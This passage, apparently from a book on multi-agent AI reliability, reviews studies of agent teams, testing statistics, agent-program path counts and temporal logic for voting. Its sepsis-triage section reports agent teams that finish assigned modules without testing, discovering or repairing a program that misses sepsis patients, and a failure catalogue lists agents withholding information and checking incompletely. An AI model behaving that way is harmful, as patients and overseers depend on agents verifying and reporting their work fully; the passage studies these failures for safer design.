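All five had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget. On financial analysis, central coordination raised the average success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. On Minecraft planning, independent agents lowered the rate from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative loss of 70.0%. Across all the benchmarks and team designs, the average change was −0.3%.

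The structure of the tasks plausibly explains the two extremes. A question about a merger splits into company filings, news and effects on operations, which different agents can study at the same time. Making an object in Minecraft takes a short series of steps, each dependent on the last. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object in three turns. A team assigned the recipe and an inventory check to separate agents, and this division used up the computing budget without adding anything. With a larger budget, the teams might have fallen less far behind.

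Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under central coordination. This factor estimates, from the text that agents produce during a run, how much extra work coordination failures cause. The measure is slightly odd for independent agents because they never communicate, though they do repeat one another's mistakes with nobody to catch them. The ratio of actual failure rates is only about 1.1 to 1.3. It could not be 17.2, because the single agent already failed on about 53% of tasks.

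Kim and colleagues used a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed, to find out which features of a team predict success. Neither error amplification (p = 0.658) nor its interaction with the number of tools (p = 0.332) was statistically significant at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. Higher amplification was associated with lower success on tasks where a single agent already did well (p = 0.022), but this result is not significant after correcting for the 19 coefficients in the model.

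This doesn't show that amplification is harmless. The researchers used one amplification value per architecture for all six benchmarks, so the regression had only five distinct values. The architectures also differed in message traffic, duplicated work and overhead, which makes it nearly impossible to isolate the effect of errors. The figures support the modest conclusion that unchecked parallel work wastes more effort than work under an orchestrator. They don't show that an orchestrator makes a team better than one agent. Centralised teams succeeded on 46.3% of tasks on average, compared with 46.6% for single agents, and took nearly four times as many turns.

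Kim and colleagues consider their most robust finding to be that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. In the software and command-line tests, 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark fitted this rule, but the regression supports it less firmly than they suggest. The result that holds up in their strictest checks is the unsurprising one that teams do better on tasks where single agents do better. The term that tests whether extra agents help less on those tasks is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105) once the calculation accounts for there being only six benchmarks.

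### The sepsis-triage experiment

A team of agents can finish its task and still make a choice that a single agent built on the same model would have avoided. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied this using a task about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents received 400 synthetic records of intensive-care patients and had to write a program that decides whether to treat or discharge each patient. The researchers then ran the program on 100 other records, 28 of which described patients with sepsis.

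Treatment cost $4,000 per patient, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases, and the business goal was an average cost of no more than $1,000. The researchers made these goals jointly infeasible by design. Treating 27 of the 28 sepsis patients and nobody else would already cost too much:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient

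The budget covers at most 14 treatments, so a program that kept to it would miss at least half of the sepsis patients. The safety score is the share of sepsis patients the program treats, so it depends heavily on which goal the agents sacrificed. A low score does not necessarily mean the programming was bad.

In the team, a manager divided the program into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders, who could not message one another. All nine agents ran on the same model. In the comparison condition, one agent wrote the whole program. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the team's safety score was about 59 percentage points below the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

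Better models do not always make more dangerous teams. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A safety test of one agent therefore does not reliably predict how safe a team of its copies will be, and neither does a test of the team on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of individuals in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. A coder that finished its module to specification had completed its assigned task, even if the full program missed sepsis patients. The researchers had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent ran the complete program on real data, saw that it missed sepsis patients, and tried to fix it. Teams running on Mythos Preview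 tested the program and discovered the harm less often than single agents, and they were less likely to attempt a repair when they did discover it.

Across five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on average. After the researchers adjusted for testing, discovery and attempted repair, the difference shrank by 84%, to 3.9 points, and was no longer statistically significant. This is good evidence, but not proof, that these three behaviours explain most of the gap. The researchers assigned the team structures, so the effect of structure on the score is causal, but they only observed how much the agents tested and repaired. Forcing a team to test more might not close 84% of the gap. The model that labelled the transcripts also had each program's final score, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each positive label with a quotation. On the news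 task, the same three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, and that share was not statistically significant.

People behaved similarly in the Zurich control room in 2002. Support staff were present during the maintenance work, but BFU found that they assumed they were not responsible and saw no need to assist the controller.

Of the many ways the researchers tried to close the gap, the most effective single change was to have the manager appoint one coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the finished program and authority to modify anyone's module. This raised the safety score by an average of 26.4 points over the ordinary team, though the gain varied across models. A safety document that the manager wrote before dividing up the work raised it by 15.2 points. The two changes together raised it by 31.8 points, and only this combination reliably brought teams up to the level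 of single agents. The document seems to have worked by making the coders more cautious, since it did not lead them to test more.

Having the coders or the manager review each piece of work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with the two newest models. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety was also unreliable. This is probably the most useful result for anyone designing such a team, because a general appeal to responsibility is the easiest remedy and the one a manager is likely to try first. Results were broadly similar when Opus 4.1 teams wrote consulting proposals, where an independent ethics lead raised the teams' ethics scores above the single agent's. All the experiments used Anthropic's models, so other companies' models may respond differently.

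Since the two sepsis goals conflict, the safety lead's gains cost money. The study uses the single agent's choice as the standard, which is reasonable for a comparison, but that choice isn't necessarily the right one for a hospital. A hospital would have to decide how much it will spend to avoid a missed case, and write that into the specification. If the benefits office requires both a decision within a day and a full check of every document, but has the capacity for only one, it would likewise have to specify which takes priority. Otherwise, the way it divides up the work may determine which requirement it fails to meet.

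### Catalogues of failure

The best-known catalogue of failures in teams of language-model agents is in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). They collected over 1,600 traces, which are records of what the agents wrote and did, and distinguished 14 failure modes in three groups. Human annotators who applied the scheme separately agreed well, with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The examples in the table are from the invented benefits office.

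| Group | Failure modes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop | The intake agent starts rejecting claims, which is the eligibility agent's job |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning | The intake agent notices that a payment is a student grant but does not pass this on |
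| Task verification | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly | The payment agent confirms that a positive decision exists, but not that it concerns the same claim |

A catalogue like this is useful for reviewing a design because it lists failures that a final score would hide, but it is less useful for assigning blame. If the office pays the wrong claim, one reviewer could attribute the error to the eligibility agent's vague message and another to the payment agent's weak check, and both would be right.

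To study what happens during a discussion, Pitre and colleagues ran 7,300 tasks and analysed 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended in a wrong answer. Failures to recover from a mistake appeared in 94.9% of these debates, and faulty consensus or decisions in 83.4%. The first figure is unsurprising, because a debate that ends in a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover.

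Their comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates, at 35%. But the agents agreed too early in 71% of failed debates and only 20% of successful ones, and they kept a wrong framing of the question in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. Many of the group failures began in the second round, when the agents first saw one another's answers. This suggests that initial mistakes matter less than whether the agents correct them during the discussion.

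Better evidence reduced failures more than a different team structure did. Giving agents a search tool cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Putting one agent in charge made the groups change their minds less often but did not reduce failures overall. A runtime monitor might also help, since Pitre and colleagues could predict some kinds of failure one round ahead. However, their agents ran on fairly small open-weight models and mostly debated self-contained questions. Stronger agents that work for days on shared files may fail in other ways.

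### Agents that serve different people

The agents in all these experiments had a common task. When people have their own agents, the group can do badly even if every agent serves its user well. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues (2026) simulated four settings in which users shared a resource. The group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone.

Suppose the benefits office offers 120 interview slots and 100 claimants need one each. Each claimant's personal agent books two slots so that the claimant can choose later. The first 60 claimants take all 120 slots, 40 claimants get nothing, and 60 slots go unused. No agent has made a mistake, and an agent that booked only one slot would give up its user's choice without fixing the shortage. The two companies on the river face a similar problem.

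A single booking agent could give all 100 claimants a slot and have 20 left over. But it would be a single point of failure, and claimants in a dispute with the office might reasonably want an agent that works only for them. A simpler solution for interview slots is for the booking system to reject a second booking on the same claim. Claimants could then keep their own agents, and nobody would have to rely on those agents not to book extra slots.

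## What testing can show and where it runs out

To test the benefits office, testers run claims with known answers through it and compare its decisions with those answers. This works for both classical and language-model agents, because the testers don't need to understand how an agent reaches a decision. But a passed test is direct evidence only of how the office handled those claims on that occasion. A language-model agent may decide the same claim differently another time, so testers have to run each case several times and choose how to count the results.

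### At least one success, or success every time

If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, and its runs are independent, then over k runs:

- P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- P(success every time) = pᵏ

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a 99.9997% chance of at least one success in eight runs, but only a 16.8% chance of eight successes. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) traces the first measure to work on code-writing models in 2021 and the second to τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk from 2024. Counting any success is reasonable for code, because a programmer can run ten attempts against a test suite and keep one that passes, but the office cannot make a payment ten times and keep only the correct one.

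*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks, and on all eight attempts at a task 25% of the time. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2% (0.61⁸). It was much higher because the model solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

Newer models still show a gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as processing a refund or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts and solved 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. For Kimi K3, an open-weight model, the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%. The two models were 9 points apart on single attempts but 30 points apart on tasks solved all 20 times. The smaller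 Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time.

Li and colleagues graded each attempt by checking the database afterwards, including for changes nobody had asked for. Many failed attempts had ended cleanly after valid actions, so a tester who read only the agent's closing message would have counted some of them as successes. The simulated customers were cooperative and never changed their minds, so the results probably overstate the agents' performance somewhat.

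Estimating an agent's chance of succeeding many times in a row takes a lot of data. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the standard estimate of its chance of succeeding k times in a row is the number of ways to choose k of the successes divided by the number of ways to choose k of the runs. *AgentWorld* (2026) works this out for 8 successes in 10 runs, with k = 8. There is one way to choose eight successes from eight and 45 ways to choose eight runs from ten, so the estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%. *AgentWorld* concludes that eight users in a row have only a 2.2% chance of all having a good experience, but ten runs are too few to support that. If the true success rate were 80%, the chance would be 16.8%. With ten runs, the estimate for k = 8 can only be 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%, so it can be far off in a single experiment even though it is right on average over many.

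### Twelve metrics

Success rates omit much that matters to people who rely on an agent. Rabanser and colleagues derived twelve metrics in four dimensions from concerns that recur in aviation, nuclear power, railways and similar industries.

| Dimension | Metrics | How testers measure them |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar cost | Run each task several times and compare the runs |
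| Robustness | Performance under tool faults; under changed data formats and tool interfaces; under reworded instructions | Divide the success rate under each change by the normal success rate |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score | Ask the agent how confident it is after each task and compare this with the result |
| Safety | Compliance with rules; severity of violations | Have a language model read the record of each run and grade any violations |

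An agent is well calibrated if, among the tasks on which it reports 80% confidence, it succeeds on 80%. Discrimination is its ability to report higher confidence on its successes than on its failures. An agent that reports 70% on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated but does not help a caseworker decide which claims to recheck. The Brier score, based on the average squared difference between confidence and result, reflects both.

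Outcome consistency is the metric closest to the question of repeated success. For T tasks, with p̂ the share of runs in which the agent solved a given task:

outcome consistency = (1/T) × Σ (2p̂ − 1)²

If an agent solves a task in 4 of 5 runs, p̂ is 0.8 and the task scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. If it solves the task in 3 of 5 runs, the score is 0.04. A task scores 1 if the agent solves it every time or fails it every time.

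The metric is meant to be independent of accuracy, so an eligibility agent that wrongly counts every student grant as income gets a perfect score. Once somebody finds a consistent error like this, the office can at least send those claims to a caseworker. Testing with only five runs also slightly overstates an erratic agent's consistency. If the agent solves a task exactly half the time, its true consistency is 0, but because of chance variation, a five-run test will give it a score of 0.2 on average.

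### Two years of small gains

Rabanser and colleagues applied the metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, the newest including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests web research, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Each model ran every task five times. The researchers also reworded each instruction in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

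Over those two years, overall reliability improved only a little while accuracy rose substantially. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, and recent models broke fewer rules. Outcome consistency stayed low, and agents were better at choosing the same kinds of action from run to run than at taking them in the same order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Most models handled tool failures well, but many still did worse when instructions were reworded. For the benefits office, sensitivity to wording is more worrying than tool failures, since claimants rarely describe their circumstances in the words a tester would choose.

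One objection is that reliability needs no separate attention, because a sufficiently capable agent would succeed every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent that never fails, but point out that current agents are far from that. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose faults in computer systems, gives the objection more support than they do. It compares two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, over three runs per case. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol, but the share solved in only some runs was 7–8%, compared with 32–36% for Luna. Sol's advantage was therefore mostly in repeating its successes. The study covers two models on one kind of work, so it doesn't overturn the broader finding, but it suggests that inconsistency isn't a permanent feature of language-model agents.

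A single run can be misleading. In the same experiment, one agent's score with Luna was 62%, 69% or 76% depending on the run, a difference large enough to reverse its ranking against a rival.

Running the same tasks more times does not make up for having too few tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation between runs of one task from variation between tasks. Suppose an agent always solves 80% of the tasks in some line of work and never solves the rest. Running 26 tasks five times each then gives no more information than running them once each. The margin of error on the success rate is about 15 percentage points either way, but treating the 130 runs as independent would wrongly give about 7.

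A test's answer key can be wrong too. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers found errors in 24 of them, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. On the corrected set, accuracy rose and the agents' calibration looked better, because the faulty key had marked confident, correct answers as wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow sample and that they tried only one arrangement of tools and prompts for each. They also minimized the models' randomness where they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. The most important limit for the benefits office is that they tested single agents and left teams to future work. Because agents that perform well alone can still fail as a team, the office would have to run the same tests on all three agents together.

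### The 3/n limit

Suppose the whole office decides n test claims without an error. If its true error rate is p, and the claims are independent random draws from its real workload, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so:

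p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 claims without an error, the office can therefore say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 0.3%. This means that if the rate were higher, a test with no errors would happen less than one time in 20. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.3%. An office with an error rate of 0.3% could pass this test and still make about 3,000 mistakes in a year with a million claims.

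| Error rate to rule out | Claims needed without an error | Time to receive them at a million claims a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 600 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 11 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 3 years |

If the testers find one error, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and they need over 50% more claims to reach the same conclusion.

For a system that runs continuously, testers count hours instead of claims. To show that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, the order of magnitude that aviation regulators set for each catastrophic condition, they would need about three billion hours without a failure. One system would take roughly 340,000 years to accumulate those hours. Ten thousand identical copies running day and night would take 34 years, and the product would be obsolete by then.

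*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) is the classic statement of this problem. It considers a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. Even 10,000 copies running at once would take about 114 years to produce one failure between them, and one failure is weak statistical evidence.

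Butler and Finelli then examined the obvious ways around the problem. The first is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, removing six bugs from a program cut its probability of failure per input from 98% to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

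The second is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let them vote. As with agents that vote, the benefit depends on the versions making errors independently. In an experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs, Knight and Leveson found far more simultaneous errors than independence predicts. No feasible test could establish independence for very reliable programs. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it, even though that rate would be hundreds of times higher than independence predicts.

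The third way works for systems that receive inputs rarely in real life but can be fed them quickly in a test, so that years of operation fit into a short time. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing a system with one input a month, at a tenth of a second per test, would take 16 days instead of a million years. They considered this irrelevant to flight control, which handles ten or more inputs a second, but it suits the benefits office. The office can replay old claims on many computers at once instead of waiting three years for three million new ones.

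The office would still need to know the right answer to each claim. If a caseworker takes ten minutes to work it out, three million claims take 500,000 hours, or about 300 years of full-time work. A short program can check much faster that every payment had a positive decision on the same claim. The slow part is therefore checking whether the eligibility decisions were lawful, and those decisions are also where the agents are most likely to go wrong.

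The calculation also depends on the test claims resembling the real ones. Rabanser and colleagues point out that classical reliability figures assume an agreed definition of failure, a known distribution of demands and stated operating conditions, and that agents which browse the web or follow open-ended instructions generally have none of these. An office that receives a few standard forms comes much closer to meeting these assumptions than a general-purpose assistant does. Even so, Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the levels of reliability that can be scientifically justified as "relatively modest". Testing can support a figure of one error in 10,000, and sometimes one in a million, but not one catastrophe in a billion hours.

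### Counting the paths through an agent program

Testers who can read a classical agent's program could try to test everything it might do. Winikoff and Cranefield calculated how many tests this would take for agents built on beliefs, desires and intentions in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (2014). In such a program, each goal has several alternative plans, and each plan is a sequence of actions and smaller goals. A path through the program is one complete course of events, including which plans the agent tried and which actions failed.

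Take a goal with two plans, A and B, each consisting of one action. If the agent gives up after a failure, there are four paths, because it picks A or B and the action succeeds or fails. Agents of this type usually try another plan when one fails, which leads to six paths:

- A succeeds.
- B succeeds.
- A fails and B succeeds.
- B fails and A succeeds.
- A fails and then B fails.
- B fails and then A fails.

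The effect of recovery from failure multiplies at every level of goals. A program with three levels of goals, two plans for every goal, and two smaller goals in every plan above the lowest level has 21 goals, 42 plans and 62 actions. Without recovery, a goal at the lowest level can succeed in 2 ways, a goal above it in 2 × 2² = 8 ways, and the top goal in 2 × 8² = 128 ways. Adding 614 ways to fail gives 742 paths, a reasonable number to test. With recovery, the total is about 24 trillion, and covering them all at a thousand tests a second would take nearly 800 years. By comparison, an ordinary program with 62 statements and no loops has at most 7 billion paths, and usually far fewer.

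Recovery makes the agent more reliable but harder to test. In a somewhat larger program whose actions each fail 5% of the time, Winikoff and Cranefield found that trying other plans cut the chance of overall failure from 72% to 0.8%. That gain is too large to give up for easier testing. But the remaining failures are spread over a vast number of rare paths, so ordinary tests will seldom reach any particular one.

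These programs are unrealistically regular, so Winikoff and Cranefield also analysed a workflow with 57 goals from the carmaker Daimler. It had 294,912 successful paths without recovery and between about a trillion and 300 quintillion with it, depending on how many actions each plan contains. The analysis covers one agent pursuing one goal. When several agents act at once, the order of their steps can also vary. Two agents that take ten steps each can interleave them in 184,756 ways, even if neither ever faces a choice or fails. Many of those orders will lead to the same result, but the tester has to know which ones.

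Covering every path is a very demanding standard, and testers more often aim for branch coverage, which requires only that the tests take each branch in the program at least once. Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, found that the program with 24 trillion paths needs 141 tests by this standard. A program with 363 actions needs 6,391, compared with more than 10¹⁰⁷ to cover every path. Agent programs still mostly required more tests than ordinary programs of the same size, but the numbers are manageable.

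Branch coverage can miss faults that depend on a combination of branches. Suppose the intake agent gets addresses from a population register, or from an old file if the register is down. One test has the register down and ends in a refusal, and another has it working and ends in a payment. Together they cover both sources and both decisions, but they would not reveal that the payment agent can't read addresses in the old file's format. Winikoff calls branch coverage a minimal requirement and notes the argument for covering paths when an agent's behaviour depends on its history. Branch coverage is a sensible minimum for the office's ordinary code, but combinations that look dangerous need extra tests.

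A language-model agent has no comparable list of branches to cover, because its decision rule is in the model's weights. Rabanser and colleagues suggest measuring coverage by kinds of behaviour or known types of failure instead, but nobody can count the kinds that haven't been identified.

### When evidence expires

Test results describe the version of the system that was tested. Pan and colleagues advise documenting every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retesting the affected parts, because the earlier evidence may no longer be valid. If the office's system passes 900 test claims, then switches to a new language model and passes another 100, only the last 100 results apply to the current system. The 3/n limit on its error rate is therefore 3%, rather than the 0.3% that 1,000 clean results would give.

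Strictly speaking, a repaired system has no test record of its own. Suppose the office makes one error in 30,000 test claims and a programmer fixes the cause. The new version is probably better, but the repair may have introduced another fault. Much of the old evidence may still be relevant if the change was small and isolated, but that is a judgement about the design, and the test results alone cannot justify it.

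A change to one agent can invalidate the evidence that another, unchanged agent works correctly. Say a new version of the intake agent starts to write 4 March as 04/03 instead of 03/04. The eligibility agent now reads it as 3 April and rejects some claims as late. Every test of the eligibility agent on its own would still pass. After a change to any one agent, the office has to retest the connections between agents as well as the agent that changed. This is harder when another organisation runs one of the agents and updates it without notice.

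Frequent updates can make some claims impossible to prove by testing. If a system needs a year of operation without failure to support a reliability figure and its supplier changes the model every three months, no version runs long enough to supply the evidence. The same problem affects Waymo's 271 million driverless miles. Even if no car had had a particular kind of crash in that distance, the miles would only show that such crashes happen less than about once in 90 million miles, and only if the software had stayed the same throughout. Keeping a tested version in use for longer keeps the test evidence applicable, but it also delays repairs to known faults.

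### What running the system can reveal

Testing remains a good way to find faults because a single failed test proves that a system violates a safety property, although no number of passed tests proves that it never will. Testers looking for faults should therefore deliberately choose difficult cases. If a rare type of claim makes up one in 10,000, a random sample of 600 has a 94% chance of containing none, but a tester who knows about it can write 20 examples. The 3/n limit does not apply to deliberately chosen cases, so an office needs both a random sample to estimate its error rate and a selected set to look for faults.

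Tests also exercise the real system, including parts that nobody thought to describe. In *Assurance of Agent Systems*, Winikoff (2010) wrote a program for a robot that collects rubbish from a grid and carries it to bins, then argued on paper that the program would always finish. He defined a number that reaches zero when the grid is clean and the robot is empty-handed. He argued that every action except moving reduces this number, and that the robot never moves twice in a row.

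When he ran the program with a mistaken record of where the rubbish was, it failed in several ways. If the record listed rubbish in an empty place, the robot kept trying to pick it up forever. If the record listed a dirty place as clean, the robot stopped and left the rubbish there. In other cases the program aborted because none of its plans applied. The argument relied on an unstated assumption that the robot's record always matched the world.

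Professional programmers have made the same kind of mistake. Binary search, a standard method of finding an item in a sorted list, had a published proof of correctness. Years later, Joshua Bloch found that his version in the Java library failed on very large lists, because adding two positions could produce a number too big for the computer to store. The proof relied on this never happening. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned readers that he had only proved some of his code correct, not tried it.

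Some of the most important faults are in how people use the system. Winikoff cites an analysis of roughly 1,100 computer-related accidental deaths up to 1992, which attributed over 90% to faulty interaction between people and computers and no more than 3% to software bugs. The figures are old, and software now controls far more. Still, a trial in the benefits office with its usual caseworkers and screens might show that staff approve whatever the eligibility agent recommends because the claimant's documents are three clicks away. A proof about the three agents would not reveal this unless somebody had thought to include the caseworkers and the screen.

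## Stating requirements precisely enough to check

A program that examines every possible run of a system can't use judgement in doubtful cases as a human tester can, so it needs each requirement as a formula with exactly one meaning. Much of the difficulty comes from short everyday words, such as *never* in "never pay a claim without a decision", *can* and *find out* in "nobody can find out how she voted", and *should* and *usually* in "claims should usually take less than a month". Logicians have developed formal languages for expressing all of these.

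### Always and eventually

Temporal logic describes the order of events in a run. It starts from statements that are true or false at each moment, such as paid(c), which means that the office has paid claim c. It combines them with ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and → ("if … then"), and adds four operators:

- X φ: φ is true at the next moment.
- G φ: φ is true now and at every later moment.
- F φ: φ is true now or at some later moment.
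- φ U ψ: ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every moment until then.

Let approved(c) mean that a positive decision on claim c is on file. For every claim c, the benefits office's two original requirements are then:

G (paid(c) → approved(c))

G (complete(c) → F decided(c))

In words, whenever the office has paid a claim, a positive decision on that claim is on file, and whenever a claim is complete, the office decides it then or later.

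Writing the formulas raises questions that the English sentences leave open. If the office pays a claim and later reverses its decision, approved(c) becomes false while paid(c) stays true, which violates the first formula. If nobody intended that, approved(c) should mean that the office has approved the claim at some time. *Natural Strategic Abilities in Voting Protocols* (Jamroga, Kurpiewski and Malvone, 2020) handles a similar problem by using two versions of some statements, one that is true only while a voter is making a check and one that stays true afterwards.

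Each of these formulas describes a single run. An A in front means that every possible run satisfies the formula, and an E means that at least one does. *Verification of the Socio-Technical Aspects of Voting* uses this to write a requirement against ballot stuffing in the Polish postal vote:

A G (ballots received ≤ election packages sent)

A voting system might be required to ensure that, on every run and at every moment, the number of ballots correctly received is no higher than the number of packages sent out. This requirement is weak because someone could intercept packages and fill in the ballots without violating it.

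### Power and knowledge in voting

The same study requires that the authorities have no strategy for removing certain votes, such as those for a particular candidate. Temporal logic can only approximate this requirement, because it concerns what the authorities could bring about. "No run loses such a vote" is too strict, because a voter who forgets to sign her voting card can lose her own vote. "Not every run loses those votes" is too lenient, because the authorities might be able to remove them whenever they like but not do so on some runs.

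Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) has an operator for this. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ ψ means that the group A has a strategy that makes ψ true whatever everyone else does, where a strategy fixes the group's actions in every situation that can arise. For the two companies on the river, ⟨⟨company 1, company 2⟩⟩ F clean is true, because both can treat their wastewater. ⟨⟨company 1⟩⟩ F clean is false, because the other company can keep discharging. For a municipal office and a candidate j, the unwanted ability is:

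⟨⟨office⟩⟩ G (for every voter i: (registeredᵢ ∧ prefersᵢⱼ ∧ election over) → ¬talliedᵢⱼ)

This formula means that the office has a strategy which ensures that, once the election is over, the tally contains no vote for j from any voter registered there who prefers j. The election is safe in this respect if the formula is false. For example, the office might send j's supporters ballots with an invalid stamp. Ballots with photocopied stamps went out in 2020.

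Secrecy requires a further operator, K, for knowledge. K_a φ means that agent a knows φ, which is true if φ holds in every situation that a can't distinguish from the actual one. *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities* (Belardinelli, Condurache et al., 2022) describes a toy election in which a voter picks one of two candidates and can later send a signal over a separate channel that flips her vote. Suppose a coercer watches her first choice but can't observe the channel. The situations with and without the signal look the same to him, so he doesn't know how her vote will count.

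A vote's secrecy depends on whether another possible run would have looked the same to the coercer but contained a different vote, so one can't check it from a single run. Secrecy therefore falls outside Alpern and Schneider's division into safety and liveness, which covers every requirement that one can check run by run.

A voting system is receipt-free if it gives the voter no evidence with which she could prove how she voted. Jamroga and colleagues formalise this as:

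⋀ᵢ ¬⟨⟨coercer, voter⟩⟩≤k G (end → (K_coercer votedᵢ ∨ K_coercer ¬votedᵢ))

- ⋀ᵢ: what follows holds for every candidate i.
- ¬⟨⟨coercer, voter⟩⟩: the coercer and the voter, working together, have no strategy that guarantees the rest.
- ≤k: only strategies up to a certain complexity, k, count.
- G (end → …): at every moment, if the voting has ended, then the part in brackets is true.
- K_coercer votedᵢ: the coercer knows that she voted for i.
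- K_coercer ¬votedᵢ: the coercer knows that she did not vote for i.

The formula means that there is no candidate for whom the coercer and the voter can together ensure that the coercer knows, once voting has ended, whether she voted for that candidate. The voter is grouped with the coercer because she may want to sell her vote. If the formula covered only what the coercer could do alone, a system that gave every voter a signed record of her vote could satisfy it, because he could not get the record without her help.

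Coercion resistance concerns a voter who doesn't want to cooperate with a coercer. Belardinelli and colleagues define it as her ability to vote as she intends while appearing to comply, whatever the coercer does. In the toy election, she can do this by obeying in front of him and sending the signal later, provided he cannot watch or block the separate channel.

What a person can do may also depend on what she knows. Suppose a claimant qualifies for a benefit under exactly one of two headings, doesn't know which, and may tick only one box. She has what Belardinelli and colleagues call objective ability, because ticking the right box works from the actual starting situation. Subjective ability requires one strategy that works from every starting situation she considers possible, and ticking either box would fail in one of them. A public office that promises that people "can" obtain a benefit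 should usually mean subjective ability.

### Plans that a voter can follow

ATL allows any strategy, even one with a separate instruction for each of a billion situations, which a voter could not remember. Jamroga and colleagues therefore use natural strategies, which are short ordered lists of rules such as "if you have a ballot, scan it". The complexity of a strategy is the total number of symbols in its conditions, excluding parentheses. For example, the condition "the check succeeded ∨ the check failed" has three symbols, counting each statement as one and the "or" as one.

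They apply this to vVote, a system that the Australian state of Victoria used in 2014 for remote voters and voters with disabilities. The voter shreds the printed list of candidates, which is in random order, and keeps a receipt showing her preferences in that order. A coercer cannot read her vote from the receipt without the list, but she can check that the same entry appears on a public website. One plan for voting and making this check has nine rules. Seven have conditions with one symbol, one has three and one has five, so its complexity is 15. The formula

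⟨⟨voter⟩⟩≤15 F end

is therefore true. The voter has a plan of complexity at most 15 that gets her to the end of the procedure.

| Plan | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Voter votes and makes the online check | 15 |
| The same, with the online check modelled as two comparisons | 17 |
| The same, with every symbol compared separately | 29 |
| Voter votes and also makes two optional checks at the polling station | 21 |
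| Coercer orders a vote, demands proof and punishes disobedience | 16 |
| Coercer infects a voting machine and replaces a vote | 6 |

The first three rows describe the same task at different levels of detail, so a plan's complexity has no absolute meaning and can only be compared with that of plans from equally detailed models. It also doesn't measure how long a plan takes. For a serial number with n symbols and a ballot with m preferences, the most detailed plan takes 9 + (2n + 1) + (2m + 1) steps. With 10 symbols and 8 preferences, that is 47 steps, but the complexity is still 29 because "compare the next symbol" is a short rule no matter how often the voter repeats it.

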